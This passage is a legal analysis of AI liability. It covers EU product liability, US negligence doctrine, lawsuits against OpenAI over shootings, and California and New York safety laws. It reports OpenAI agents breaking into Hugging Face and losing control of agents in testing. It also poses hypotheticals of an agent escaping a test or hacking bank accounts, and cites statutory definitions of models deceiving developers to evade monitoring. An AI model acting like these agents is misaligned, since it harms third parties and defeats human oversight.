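A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large can expect, which is similar to California's consumer-expectations test.

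Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as the predictable behavior of children. OpenAI's argument that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT would probably be weaker under this rule. Courts must also consider a product's ability to learn after sale. They assess its safety up to the moment it leaves the manufacturer's control, and a developer keeps control as long as it can send out updates.

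Warnings protect a manufacturer less than they might in the United States because, under the recitals, listing every conceivable side effect does not make a defective product safe. Developers do get some protection when they improve their products, since a better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective. A court could consider a withdrawal like that of OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update, but could not presume a defect from the withdrawal alone.

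The directive does not require developers to issue updates, but failing to issue one can make them liable. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. That defense is unavailable if the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. For example, if researchers publish a trick that defeats a chatbot's suicide safeguards and the developer does nothing for six months, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe at launch.

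### Compensation and defenses

The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological damage. It also covers damage to property, unless the property was used only for work, and loss of data not used professionally. The directive removes the old €500 threshold for property claims (Eversheds Sutherland, *Same Rules; Different Routes*, 2026). Compensation for pain and suffering still depends on national law.

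Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face could not have used it against OpenAI over the 2026 break-in. The directive also does not cover purely financial losses, privacy breaches or discrimination, so someone who loses a job offer because of a biased hiring model would have to claim under another law.

The most important defense for AI developers is probably that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect undiscoverable. The developer must prove that nobody could have discovered it using the most advanced knowledge accessible while the developer controlled the product, so the developer's own ignorance is irrelevant. A danger that was undiscoverable at launch can become discoverable later, when someone publishes a paper about it. A developer whose own testers found the danger could hardly call it undiscoverable.

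Member states may restrict this defense. Finland excludes it altogether, while Germany keeps it for everything except genetically engineered products, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault, but not because a third party was. If a defective chatbot contributed to a shooting, the gunman's guilt would not reduce what the developer owes the victims, though they would still have to prove that the chatbot was defective and that the defect contributed to their harm.

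### How a claimant obtains internal records

Courts in much of continental Europe have never allowed anything as broad as American discovery. The directive introduces a narrower procedure, in Article 9:

1. The claimant sues and presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The claimant asks the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence that the defendant has at its disposal.
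3. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets and other confidential information.
4. The defendant hands over the evidence. The court may require it to compile new documents from information it already holds, and to present them in an understandable form.
5. If the defendant fails to comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

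A defendant can also ask for the claimant's evidence, such as a complete chat history.

National lawmakers had to fill in several details. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that Germany's new act also allows disclosure orders against third parties, which could include a developer's suppliers or a market regulator. These third parties can refuse to reveal trade secrets, and their refusal creates no presumption against the developer. The court can appoint an expert to assess what must stay confidential in especially sensitive material, such as source code or training data. During that assessment, only the other side's lawyers have access to the material.

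Reed Smith warns that many member states do not treat communications with a company's in-house lawyers as privileged. A safety board that relies on those lawyers to keep its discussions confidential may therefore have less protection in Europe than it expects.

### What the court can presume

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant but lets the court presume some of what the claimant would otherwise have to prove. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

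| What has happened, or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The developer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of damage | Causation |
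| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The presumption for excessive difficulty will probably matter most in AI cases. The recitals give machine learning as an example of complex technology and state that a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics or how these make causation harder to prove. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or a causal link, is likely. This eases the claimant's burden in countries whose courts usually demand a high degree of probability, though it would seem less generous to an American lawyer used to "more likely than not".

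### An example: a request for test results

Suppose a developer releases a new chatbot across the EU in March 2027. Over four months, it increasingly agrees with a man in Cologne that his neighbors are poisoning him, and he is hospitalized with psychosis. He sues in a German court and asks for the developer's internal tests of how the chatbot responds to delusions in long conversations.

To make his claim plausible, he submits his chat logs, a psychiatrist's report and a blog post in which the developer admitted that its safeguards weaken over long conversations. According to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*, disclosure under the German draft can cover testing materials, design records and monitoring data. The developer objects that the tests are trade secrets and that the man is fishing for evidence. The judge orders the developer to hand over the test reports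 for this model and the safety board's review of them, and to compile a table of failure rates by conversation length from its existing data. The judge refuses a request for every email that mentions safety, because it is disproportionate.

If the table shows that the chatbot endorsed delusions in 2% of short conversations and 30% of long ones, the man has direct evidence of a defect and may not need a presumption. The developer also cannot realistically argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

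If the developer refuses to comply, the court presumes that the chatbot was defective. The developer can try to rebut this, but its best evidence of safety may be in the files it is withholding. The court will also presume that the defect caused the man's psychosis, but only if psychosis is typical of this kind of defect. It will judge that mainly by similar cases, and there are few so far. Otherwise he has to prove causation, or argue that proving it is excessively difficult and that a causal link is likely.

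If the developer instead disclosed everything and the evidence was ambiguous, the man could rely on the excessive-difficulty presumption for both defect and causation. The developer's best reply might be medical records showing that he had psychotic episodes before he used the chatbot.

The developer may also never have run such tests, in which case it has no results to disclose and escapes the presumption for withholding them. This seems to create a fairly weak incentive not to test, because the state-of-knowledge defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, and a developer without tests has little evidence to rebut the other presumptions.

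### Objections to the new rules

Jones Day, a law firm that advises manufacturers, warns in *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* that the presumptions might significantly erode the principle that the claimant must prove the case. The EU's legislators wrote in the recitals that they wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof, and claimants must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. But the warning is reasonable for AI, because almost any claim about a large language model is technically complex. Claimants should usually be able to show excessive difficulty, so the main dispute will be over what counts as "likely".

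BEUC, the federation of European consumer organizations, wanted the law to go further. It campaigned for a full reversal of the burden of proof, which would have made manufacturers prove that their products were not defective. That would spare injured people an expensive argument about probability, but it would also make weak claims easier to bring over illnesses with many possible causes. The directive's compromise seems reasonable for chatbots, since the claimant usually has a record of the conversation and the developer has the tests.

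The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, raised a separate objection to the disclosure rules. It proposed an explicit ban on fishing expeditions and stricter rules on how specific a request must be. The Bundestag, the elected chamber, adopted neither proposal. Defendants must therefore rely on the general tests of plausibility, necessity and proportionality, and the protection these give will depend on how individual judges apply them.

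### How many countries are ready

At least four member states had passed the necessary laws by early December 2026: Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania and Germany. Reed Smith counted the first three in the summer, and Germany published its act on October 27. Eversheds Sutherland counted only Hungary and Croatia in November, but Reed Smith gives the Lithuanian act's number and adoption date, June 25. The Netherlands and Slovakia were close to adoption in the summer, so the total may be higher.

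Many other member states will be late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament five days before the deadline. Ireland's government says it will meet the deadline, but it had published no draft by December 4, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their state has put it into national law. An injured user in Vienna may therefore have to rely on the old rules for a while, even if a user in Munich can already use the new ones against the same developer.

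National laws will also differ somewhat, even though states may be stricter or more lenient than the directive only where it allows this. The Finnish and Swedish proposals drop the word "excessive" from the difficulty test, which would make the presumption easier to obtain. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive permits that change.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

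The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a companion law in 2022 called the AI Liability Directive. It would have set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over AI, which allege that someone behaved carelessly or broke a legal duty (EU Monitor, *Considerations on COM(2022)495*). Such claims can cover losses that product liability excludes, such as discrimination or damage to a business. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so these claims are left to national law.

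Italy has since adopted similar rules on its own. Mondaq's *Italy's Evolving AI Framework* reports that, under a decree in force since September 30, 2026, courts can order disclosure of an AI system's logs and risk management files. If a party refuses without justification, the court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. If the damage results from a breach of the EU AI Act, the court presumes that the breach caused it, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

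Four senior members of the European Parliament called in September for a new AI Liability Act, according to Báo Mới's *EU đề xuất quy định trách nhiệm pháp lý với AI*. One of them is the German conservative Axel Voss, but most of his center-right group opposes the idea. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Voss's colleague Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But a fine under the AI Act does not compensate the person or company harmed. The Green lawmaker Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability law that also covers testing and development. The product liability directive offers little help there, because a developer can defend itself by proving that it neither placed the model on the EU market nor put it into service.

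## Negligence, and a company's own safety plan as a measure of care

If OpenAI persuades American courts that ChatGPT is not a product, the people suing it can still claim negligence, which also covers harm from systems that a developer never sold. They would then have to prove carelessness. Much of the evidence on either side comes from the developer's own safety framework and what its staff did under that framework.

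### The four elements

A plaintiff has to prove duty, breach, causation and harm, and the claim fails if any one is missing.

Duty means that the developer owed the plaintiff reasonable care. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts now define duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, so defendants seldom dispute it. They do dispute it when someone else, such as a gunman, directly caused the injury.

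Breach means the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The standard is objective, so ignorance of a commonly used safety technique is no excuse. Choi adds that a reasonable developer need not adopt the latest research if few people use it yet. The jury in Adam Raine's case might therefore have to decide how well established the monitoring of long conversations was in April 2025.

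Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the carelessness, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. A developer has a fairly good argument on the second point if another company retrained its model and the retrained model behaved very differently.

A negligence claim requires harm, so a reckless launch that hurts nobody does not give rise to one. Harm usually means bodily injury or damage to property. Courts often reject claims for purely financial loss, and many restrict claims for emotional distress without physical injury.

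Few judges have yet ruled on whether an AI developer took enough care. Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, did so in May 2025, in a defamation case that the radio host Mark Walters brought after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist he had embezzled money. Cason found that OpenAI was not negligent, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Walters had argued that it was careless to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make mistakes. Cason replied that holding OpenAI liable for that would amount to strict liability, and that Walters had not identified any procedure that a careful developer would have followed but OpenAI did not. Later plaintiffs will need to be more specific about what the developer should have done.

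### The Hand formula

Judges usually tell jurors little more than to consider what a reasonably careful person would have done. Judge Learned Hand offered a more exact test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. Under his formula, skipping a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so in practice the comparison is between the burden and the expected harm that the precaution prevents.

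Suppose testers find, just before a launch, that a new chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm. Fixing it would delay the launch by four weeks and cost $30 million. Launching without the fix would cause an expected $80 million in injuries. If the fix prevents three-quarters of them, it saves $60 million, and skipping it is negligent. If it prevents only one-quarter, it saves $20 million, and launching on time is reasonable even though the company expects people to get hurt. Skipping the fix becomes negligent once it would prevent more than 37.5% of the injuries.

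The lawyers could also argue about whether reasonable care required only part of the delay. If the first two weeks of work would cost $15 million and prevent 70% of the injuries, the company should do it. But if another two weeks would cost another $15 million and raise the figure only to 75%, the extra work would prevent just $4 million in harm, and a reasonable company could stop after the first two weeks.

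At trial, the parties would argue mostly over the inputs. The jury has to judge the company by what it knew or should have known before launch. Its engineers may have disagreed at that point about how well the fix would work, and a safety board's minutes may show which estimate the company believed. The burden should also include what users lose by waiting, which is hard to put a dollar value on.

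Companies have some reason to worry about writing such calculations down. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a case about a Ford Pinto that caught fire, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages. The court criticized Ford for weighing lives against profits when it delayed fixing the car's design. So a comparison that Hand's formula seems to invite can look callous to a jury, particularly if the company counted only its own costs.

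The formula works much less well for rare catastrophes. Suppose the same $30 million would remove the risk that a model enables a cyberattack causing $1 trillion in damage. If the chance of such an attack is 1 in 10,000, the expected harm is $100 million and the company must pay for the fix. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is $10 million and it does not have to. Nobody can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for a kind of attack that has never happened.

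Even a correct estimate may not give the company enough reason to act, because a company cannot pay damages beyond its resources (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). If the developer has $100 billion and the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, it would pay only $10 million on average. It would save money by skipping the $30 million fix, even though doing so is negligent.

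Economists call a company in this position "judgment-proof". Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, suggests requiring the major developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a specialized insurer that they own together. Such an insurer could charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business, but the problem he wants to solve is real.

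### Custom and published standards

Because the numbers are so uncertain, courts also consider what other companies do. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio to receive the weather warnings, but radios were not yet standard on tugs. Hand, who also wrote this opinion, still held the tugs' owners liable, reasoning that radios were cheap compared with the cargo and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

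Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, while compliance does not guarantee that a company wins. Industry custom therefore helps plaintiffs more than defendants. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor. If it did so, OpenAI could cite the competitor's conduct in court, but a jury could find both companies careless.

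Published standards can play a similar role. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry legal force through negligence law. Its main example is the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Choi is more skeptical because the NIST framework lists broad principles, such as safety and fairness, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment". A plaintiff could probably use the framework against a developer that did no testing for a well-known danger, but it would be much less useful against one that tested and then accepted a 2% failure rate.

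Choi also considers treating AI developers more like doctors, whom courts usually judge by the accepted practices of their profession. A doctor who follows a respected minority school of thought is not negligent just because most doctors disagree. This approach could suit a field whose experts still argue about methods, and it would still treat practices that nobody defends as negligent. But AI developers have no licensing system like medicine's, and they compete to release products quickly. If courts deferred to their customs now, they could protect the kind of industry-wide delay in adopting precautions that Hand refused to excuse.

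### The developer's own rules as evidence

A developer's own safety framework is more specific than most outside standards. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that a jury could consider a police department's own rules for emergency driving when deciding whether an officer had driven carelessly. The court reasoned that an organization's safety rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions are practical. But breaking such a rule does not prove negligence, because the legal standard is still reasonable care.

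In the launch example, suppose the developer had promised in its framework to fix any serious self-harm problem before release. Breaking that promise would be good evidence that the company itself considered a four-week delay manageable, but much weaker evidence that the fix would have worked. The company could also argue that it had longer delays or cheaper fixes in mind when it made the promise.

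A developer can use the same evidence in its defense. If it ran every test in its framework and its safety board reviewed the results, it can show a jury a careful process that it designed before anyone was hurt. The plaintiff would then have to argue that the framework was too weak. That argument is easier to make in cases about a single death, since frameworks mostly deal with catastrophes. The more relevant rules in single-death cases may be in other documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guidelines for how its models should behave.

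### When a promise creates a duty

Internal rules usually help a court decide whether the developer broke a duty it already had. A promise to protect people can also create a duty where none existed. The most cited statement of this principle is section 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American injury law written by judges, lawyers and professors.

The rule applies to someone who undertakes a service for another and should recognize that it is necessary to protect third parties. That person must perform the service with reasonable care, and is liable for physical harm resulting from a failure to do so if at least one of these conditions holds:

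- The carelessness increased the risk of harm.
- The service was a duty that the other party already owed to the injured person.
- The harm happened because someone relied on the service.

In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), the Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse, but once it did and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out. Reliance matters because the sailors might have navigated differently without the lighthouse.

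Plaintiffs have begun to bring negligent undertaking claims against AI developers. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in San Francisco, lists one as the last of its seven claims. Such a claim will often be hard to prove from a safety framework alone. Most users have never read one, so they can hardly say they relied on it, and courts are more willing to find an undertaking when a company has begun a service than when it has only announced one.

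A promise to a government or a business customer is a better basis for a duty of care. After the school shooting in British Columbia, OpenAI agreed to new policies on how it works with Canadian police, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (2026). If the police did less monitoring because they expected OpenAI to report threats, a future victim could argue that the police had relied on OpenAI. The duty would cover only what OpenAI promised to do, so the case could depend on the exact wording of the new policies.

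### Do these rules punish ambitious promises?

Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, warns in *Negligence & AI* that plaintiffs can turn language meant to show commitment to best practices into a "self-imposed duty" that the company failed to meet. A developer might therefore conclude that a vague framework carries the least legal risk, since a company that promised nothing would give plaintiffs less to quote.

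Courts have already limited this problem to some extent. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court rejected a claim based on the opera's own rule about late arrivals. The court said that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence when the rule requires more than reasonable care. A developer in New York could therefore promise more than the law requires and fail to keep that promise without being liable for that alone. California courts have been more willing to let juries see such rules and decide how much weight to give them.

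Making no commitments also carries risks. If several competitors promise a test and carry it out, this suggests that the test is practical, and a developer that never considered it has a weaker defense. A vague framework also gives a careful developer less to show the jury. Statutes increasingly require specific commitments anyway. Och advises companies to keep writing policies but to make them realistic, match them to the level of risk and be able to prove that they follow them. This advice seems right, although companies could use "realistic" as an excuse to promise only what they already do.

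The stronger version of the worry is that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, according to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. A developer that discovers a danger can no longer call it unforeseeable, and its research creates documents that a plaintiff may later obtain. Yet society depends heavily on these companies to find the dangers first. Ramakrishnan concludes that the government, or independent experts with real authority, must check that developers are investigating properly.

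Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic. They cite nuclear security research, based partly on work with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that good records of risk management can significantly reduce a company's liability. But AI developers can more easily avoid investigating than nuclear operators, whose regulators can demand an investigation.

### People who never used the chatbot

American law does not generally require anyone to stop a stranger from committing a crime. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court explained that a duty to protect someone from a third party normally requires a special relationship with either the victim or the attacker. If the defendant helped create the danger, however, the ordinary duty of care applies. Plaintiffs in two groups of shooting cases argue that these exceptions apply to OpenAI.

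Phoenix Ikner killed two people and injured others at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, alleges in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that ChatGPT identified Ikner's guns from photos and explained how to use them, and that he consulted it again just before the attack. State authorities have also said that ChatGPT told him about times and places that would maximize the number of victims, according to *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* (Martin, 2026).

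Joshi argues that the conversations as a whole would have alerted any thinking human, and that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to refuse and to flag them for human review. She also cites OpenAI's safety mission and Model Spec against it, saying the spec was meant to prevent this kind of harm.

OpenAI denies that it could have known Ikner's plans and says it had no duty to warn anyone. In October it told the court that AI chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). That is a good answer to the claim that ChatGPT explained how a Glock works, which anyone can read in a manual. It is weaker if ChatGPT helped choose the time and place, since that would be closer to planning an attack than to explaining a weapon.

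Whether a court finds the crime foreseeable may depend partly on what developers have published. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that many AI companies openly acknowledge that people may misuse their systems, which makes it harder to call misuse unforeseeable. But the researchers expect states to disagree, as states already do about when gun manufacturers are liable for shootings.

OpenAI faces 41 suits from families, survivors, the province and the school district over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. In June 2025 the company's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account for conversations about gun violence. Two employees who reviewed it considered her a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities, according to the plaintiffs' claims reported in McIntyre (2026), *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. OpenAI closed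 the account without telling the police, and she opened another. In February 2026 she killed eight people, six of them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's leaders vetoed the reviewers' recommendation and that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, controlled the decision. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Altman has apologized for the failure to alert the police.

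One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for Van Rootselaar. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a patient told his therapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist in that position must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

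OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It adds that none of her more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that she sent about three messages a day from November, down from about 30, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The point about the school may matter more than the license, because California later limited therapists' liability to serious threats against reasonably identifiable victims. Even a therapist might therefore have a defense if the user never indicated whom she meant to attack.

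The plaintiffs may do better by arguing that ChatGPT helped create the danger. British Columbia alleges that the chatbot reinforced the shooter's violent thoughts. If the province can prove this, it would not need the comparison with a therapist to establish a duty. A claim of negligent undertaking looks weaker. Closing the account probably did not make the attack more likely than doing nothing would have, and nobody in Tumbler Ridge knew that OpenAI was reviewing the account.

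The province also attacks the rule that OpenAI applied. The company reserved police reports for "credible and imminent" threats, although its privacy policy allowed it to share data to protect the public, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* (2026). That permission does not show that OpenAI had a duty to call the police. Following its own threshold is evidence of care, but a jury could find the threshold too high. Calling the police takes almost no effort once two reviewers have read the chats. However, a lower threshold would apply to every similar account, and would send police to the homes of some people who were writing fiction or venting.

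Causation is also uncertain. The province says one call to the police could have prevented the attack (Narcity, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*), but it would have to show what the police would probably have done with a report eight months before the attack. The province also demands the cost of a new school. It is unclear whether this counts as recoverable harm, because American courts often refuse to let governments recover the ordinary cost of public services from a wrongdoer.

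OpenAI also wants the cases heard in Canada, arguing that they involve British Columbia's policing, mental health care and gun laws (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province replies that the chat logs and internal review records are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The families say British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs, so the choice of court could decide how much they receive. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley will hear OpenAI's motion on December 17.

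The two groups of cases show that developers can be sued whether or not humans review dangerous conversations. Joshi faults OpenAI for not having humans review them, while the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the fact that humans did. A developer would be better protected by reviewing conversations and having a reporting rule it can defend than by reviewing less, which would expose it to more claims like Joshi's.

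### Should developers pay only when they are at fault?

Scholars disagree about whether negligence is the right basis for AI liability. Choi defends it because it directs attention to the people who design, test and maintain a system. In his view, product liability treats a defect as separate from the people who made the system, which makes it easier for them to disclaim responsibility after release. He also doubts that strict liability would teach developers much, because making them pay for a harm they do not know how to prevent at reasonable cost only penalizes them. He concedes that people who think AI is not ready for public release should prefer strict liability.

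Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, partly because it accounts better for benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a model earns its developer $100 million, benefits users by another $500 million and causes $150 million in harm that no reasonable precaution would prevent. Under strict liability the developer loses $50 million and may withdraw the model, although society as a whole gains from it. Under negligence the developer can keep the model on the market, but the victims bear the $150 million.

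Ramakrishnan would nevertheless make breach easier to prove. Product liability already has a "malfunction doctrine", which sometimes lets a plaintiff reach a jury without identifying the exact defect, for instance when a new car's brakes suddenly fail. He wants a similar rule in negligence for models that behave in ways closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or that clearly fall short of legitimate expectations of safety. If a user asked an AI agent to make money and it hacked into bank accounts, the account holders could reach a jury without explaining what went wrong in training. Hugging Face could make a similar argument about the break-in by OpenAI's agents. The proposal would help less in the Florida case, where the chatbot allegedly gave a user the information he asked for.

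In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, forthcoming in the *Oregon Law Review*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for going further, with strict liability and a new use of punitive damages. Negligence cases tend to focus on precautions that a plaintiff can identify, such as a filter. A jury is poorly placed to decide whether a company should have spent another year on safety research, or not released the model at all. Under strict liability the company pays whether or not it was negligent, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no plaintiff would think of.

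Weil would use punitive damages for catastrophes too large for any company to pay for. Suppose an AI agent escapes a test and does $5 million in damage, and the evidence suggests that 1 in 10,000 such escapes would cause a $1 trillion disaster. A court could add $100 million in punitive damages, making the developer pay for the larger risk while it still can. This would address the gap that the Hand formula leaves, but it depends on the same uncertain probabilities. It would also require a change in the law, since punitive damages normally require especially bad conduct. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in this example would be 20 times the compensation.

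Courts could in theory impose strict liability without new legislation by treating advanced AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like storing explosives in a city. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this is conceivable, because only a few companies build such systems and the risks may be unusually large. But judges rarely add to the list of such activities and seldom apply the doctrine to something that has left the maker's control. A developer that runs its model on its own servers keeps some control, so it may be easier to hold strictly liable than one that lets anyone download the model.

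## Laws that turn safety commitments into duties

Legislatures have begun to require large AI developers to keep some of their safety promises whether or not anyone is hurt. A negligence suit, by contrast, starts after someone has been hurt and usually ends in a payment.

Those promises were voluntary at first. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, told the White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could penalize a company for breaking these commitments, and some of the Seoul signatories missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing a framework. But the published frameworks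 became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53, 2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version in March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Much of it repeats SB 53 almost word for word.

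Both laws cover "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. Most duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. Neither law sets the thresholds or specifies what a company must do when a model crosses one, so the main legal duty is to follow a plan the company wrote itself. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final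 version dropped the ban.

One of the ten subjects is internal governance, so a safety board's role can become a legal requirement. If a company promises in its framework that the board will review test results before every launch, it breaks state law by skipping a review, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A company can avoid this by giving its executives an exception, like the one that lets OpenAI's chief executive act without the Safety Advisory Group.

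Developers must also publish a report on each new model, and large developers must summarize their risk assessments and the results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models. Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time.

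| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Normal reporting deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
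| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

In both states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. New York originally set the maximums at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's sales. The total could be much larger if a court counted many violations. SB 53 has no rule for counting them, so a developer that skipped the same promised test on ten models might have committed one violation or ten.

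### Which incidents companies must report

The reporting duty covers only "critical safety incidents", which are narrowly defined. Loss of control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts. The term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyberattacks that a model carries out without human supervision, or a model that evades human control.

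A model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even without an injury. But the deception must show a materially greater catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Most of those events probably did not have to be reported under SB 53, because no one seems to have been physically injured. The break-in at Hugging Face might have had to be reported if the agents deceived OpenAI during it. The lawyers would then have to argue whether a test of hacking ability was also designed to provoke deception.

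OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In November a panel appointed by Governor Gavin Newsom proposed covering more incidents and cutting the 15-day deadline to 48 hours. The panel also recommended letting state officials shut down dangerous systems in an emergency, CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported. All of these changes are still proposals.

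### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with authority to investigate. This part of the law does not protect employees who tell a journalist or an outside evaluator, though other laws may apply.

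Large developers must also give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. A director would then find it hard to claim ignorance of a danger that employees had reported.

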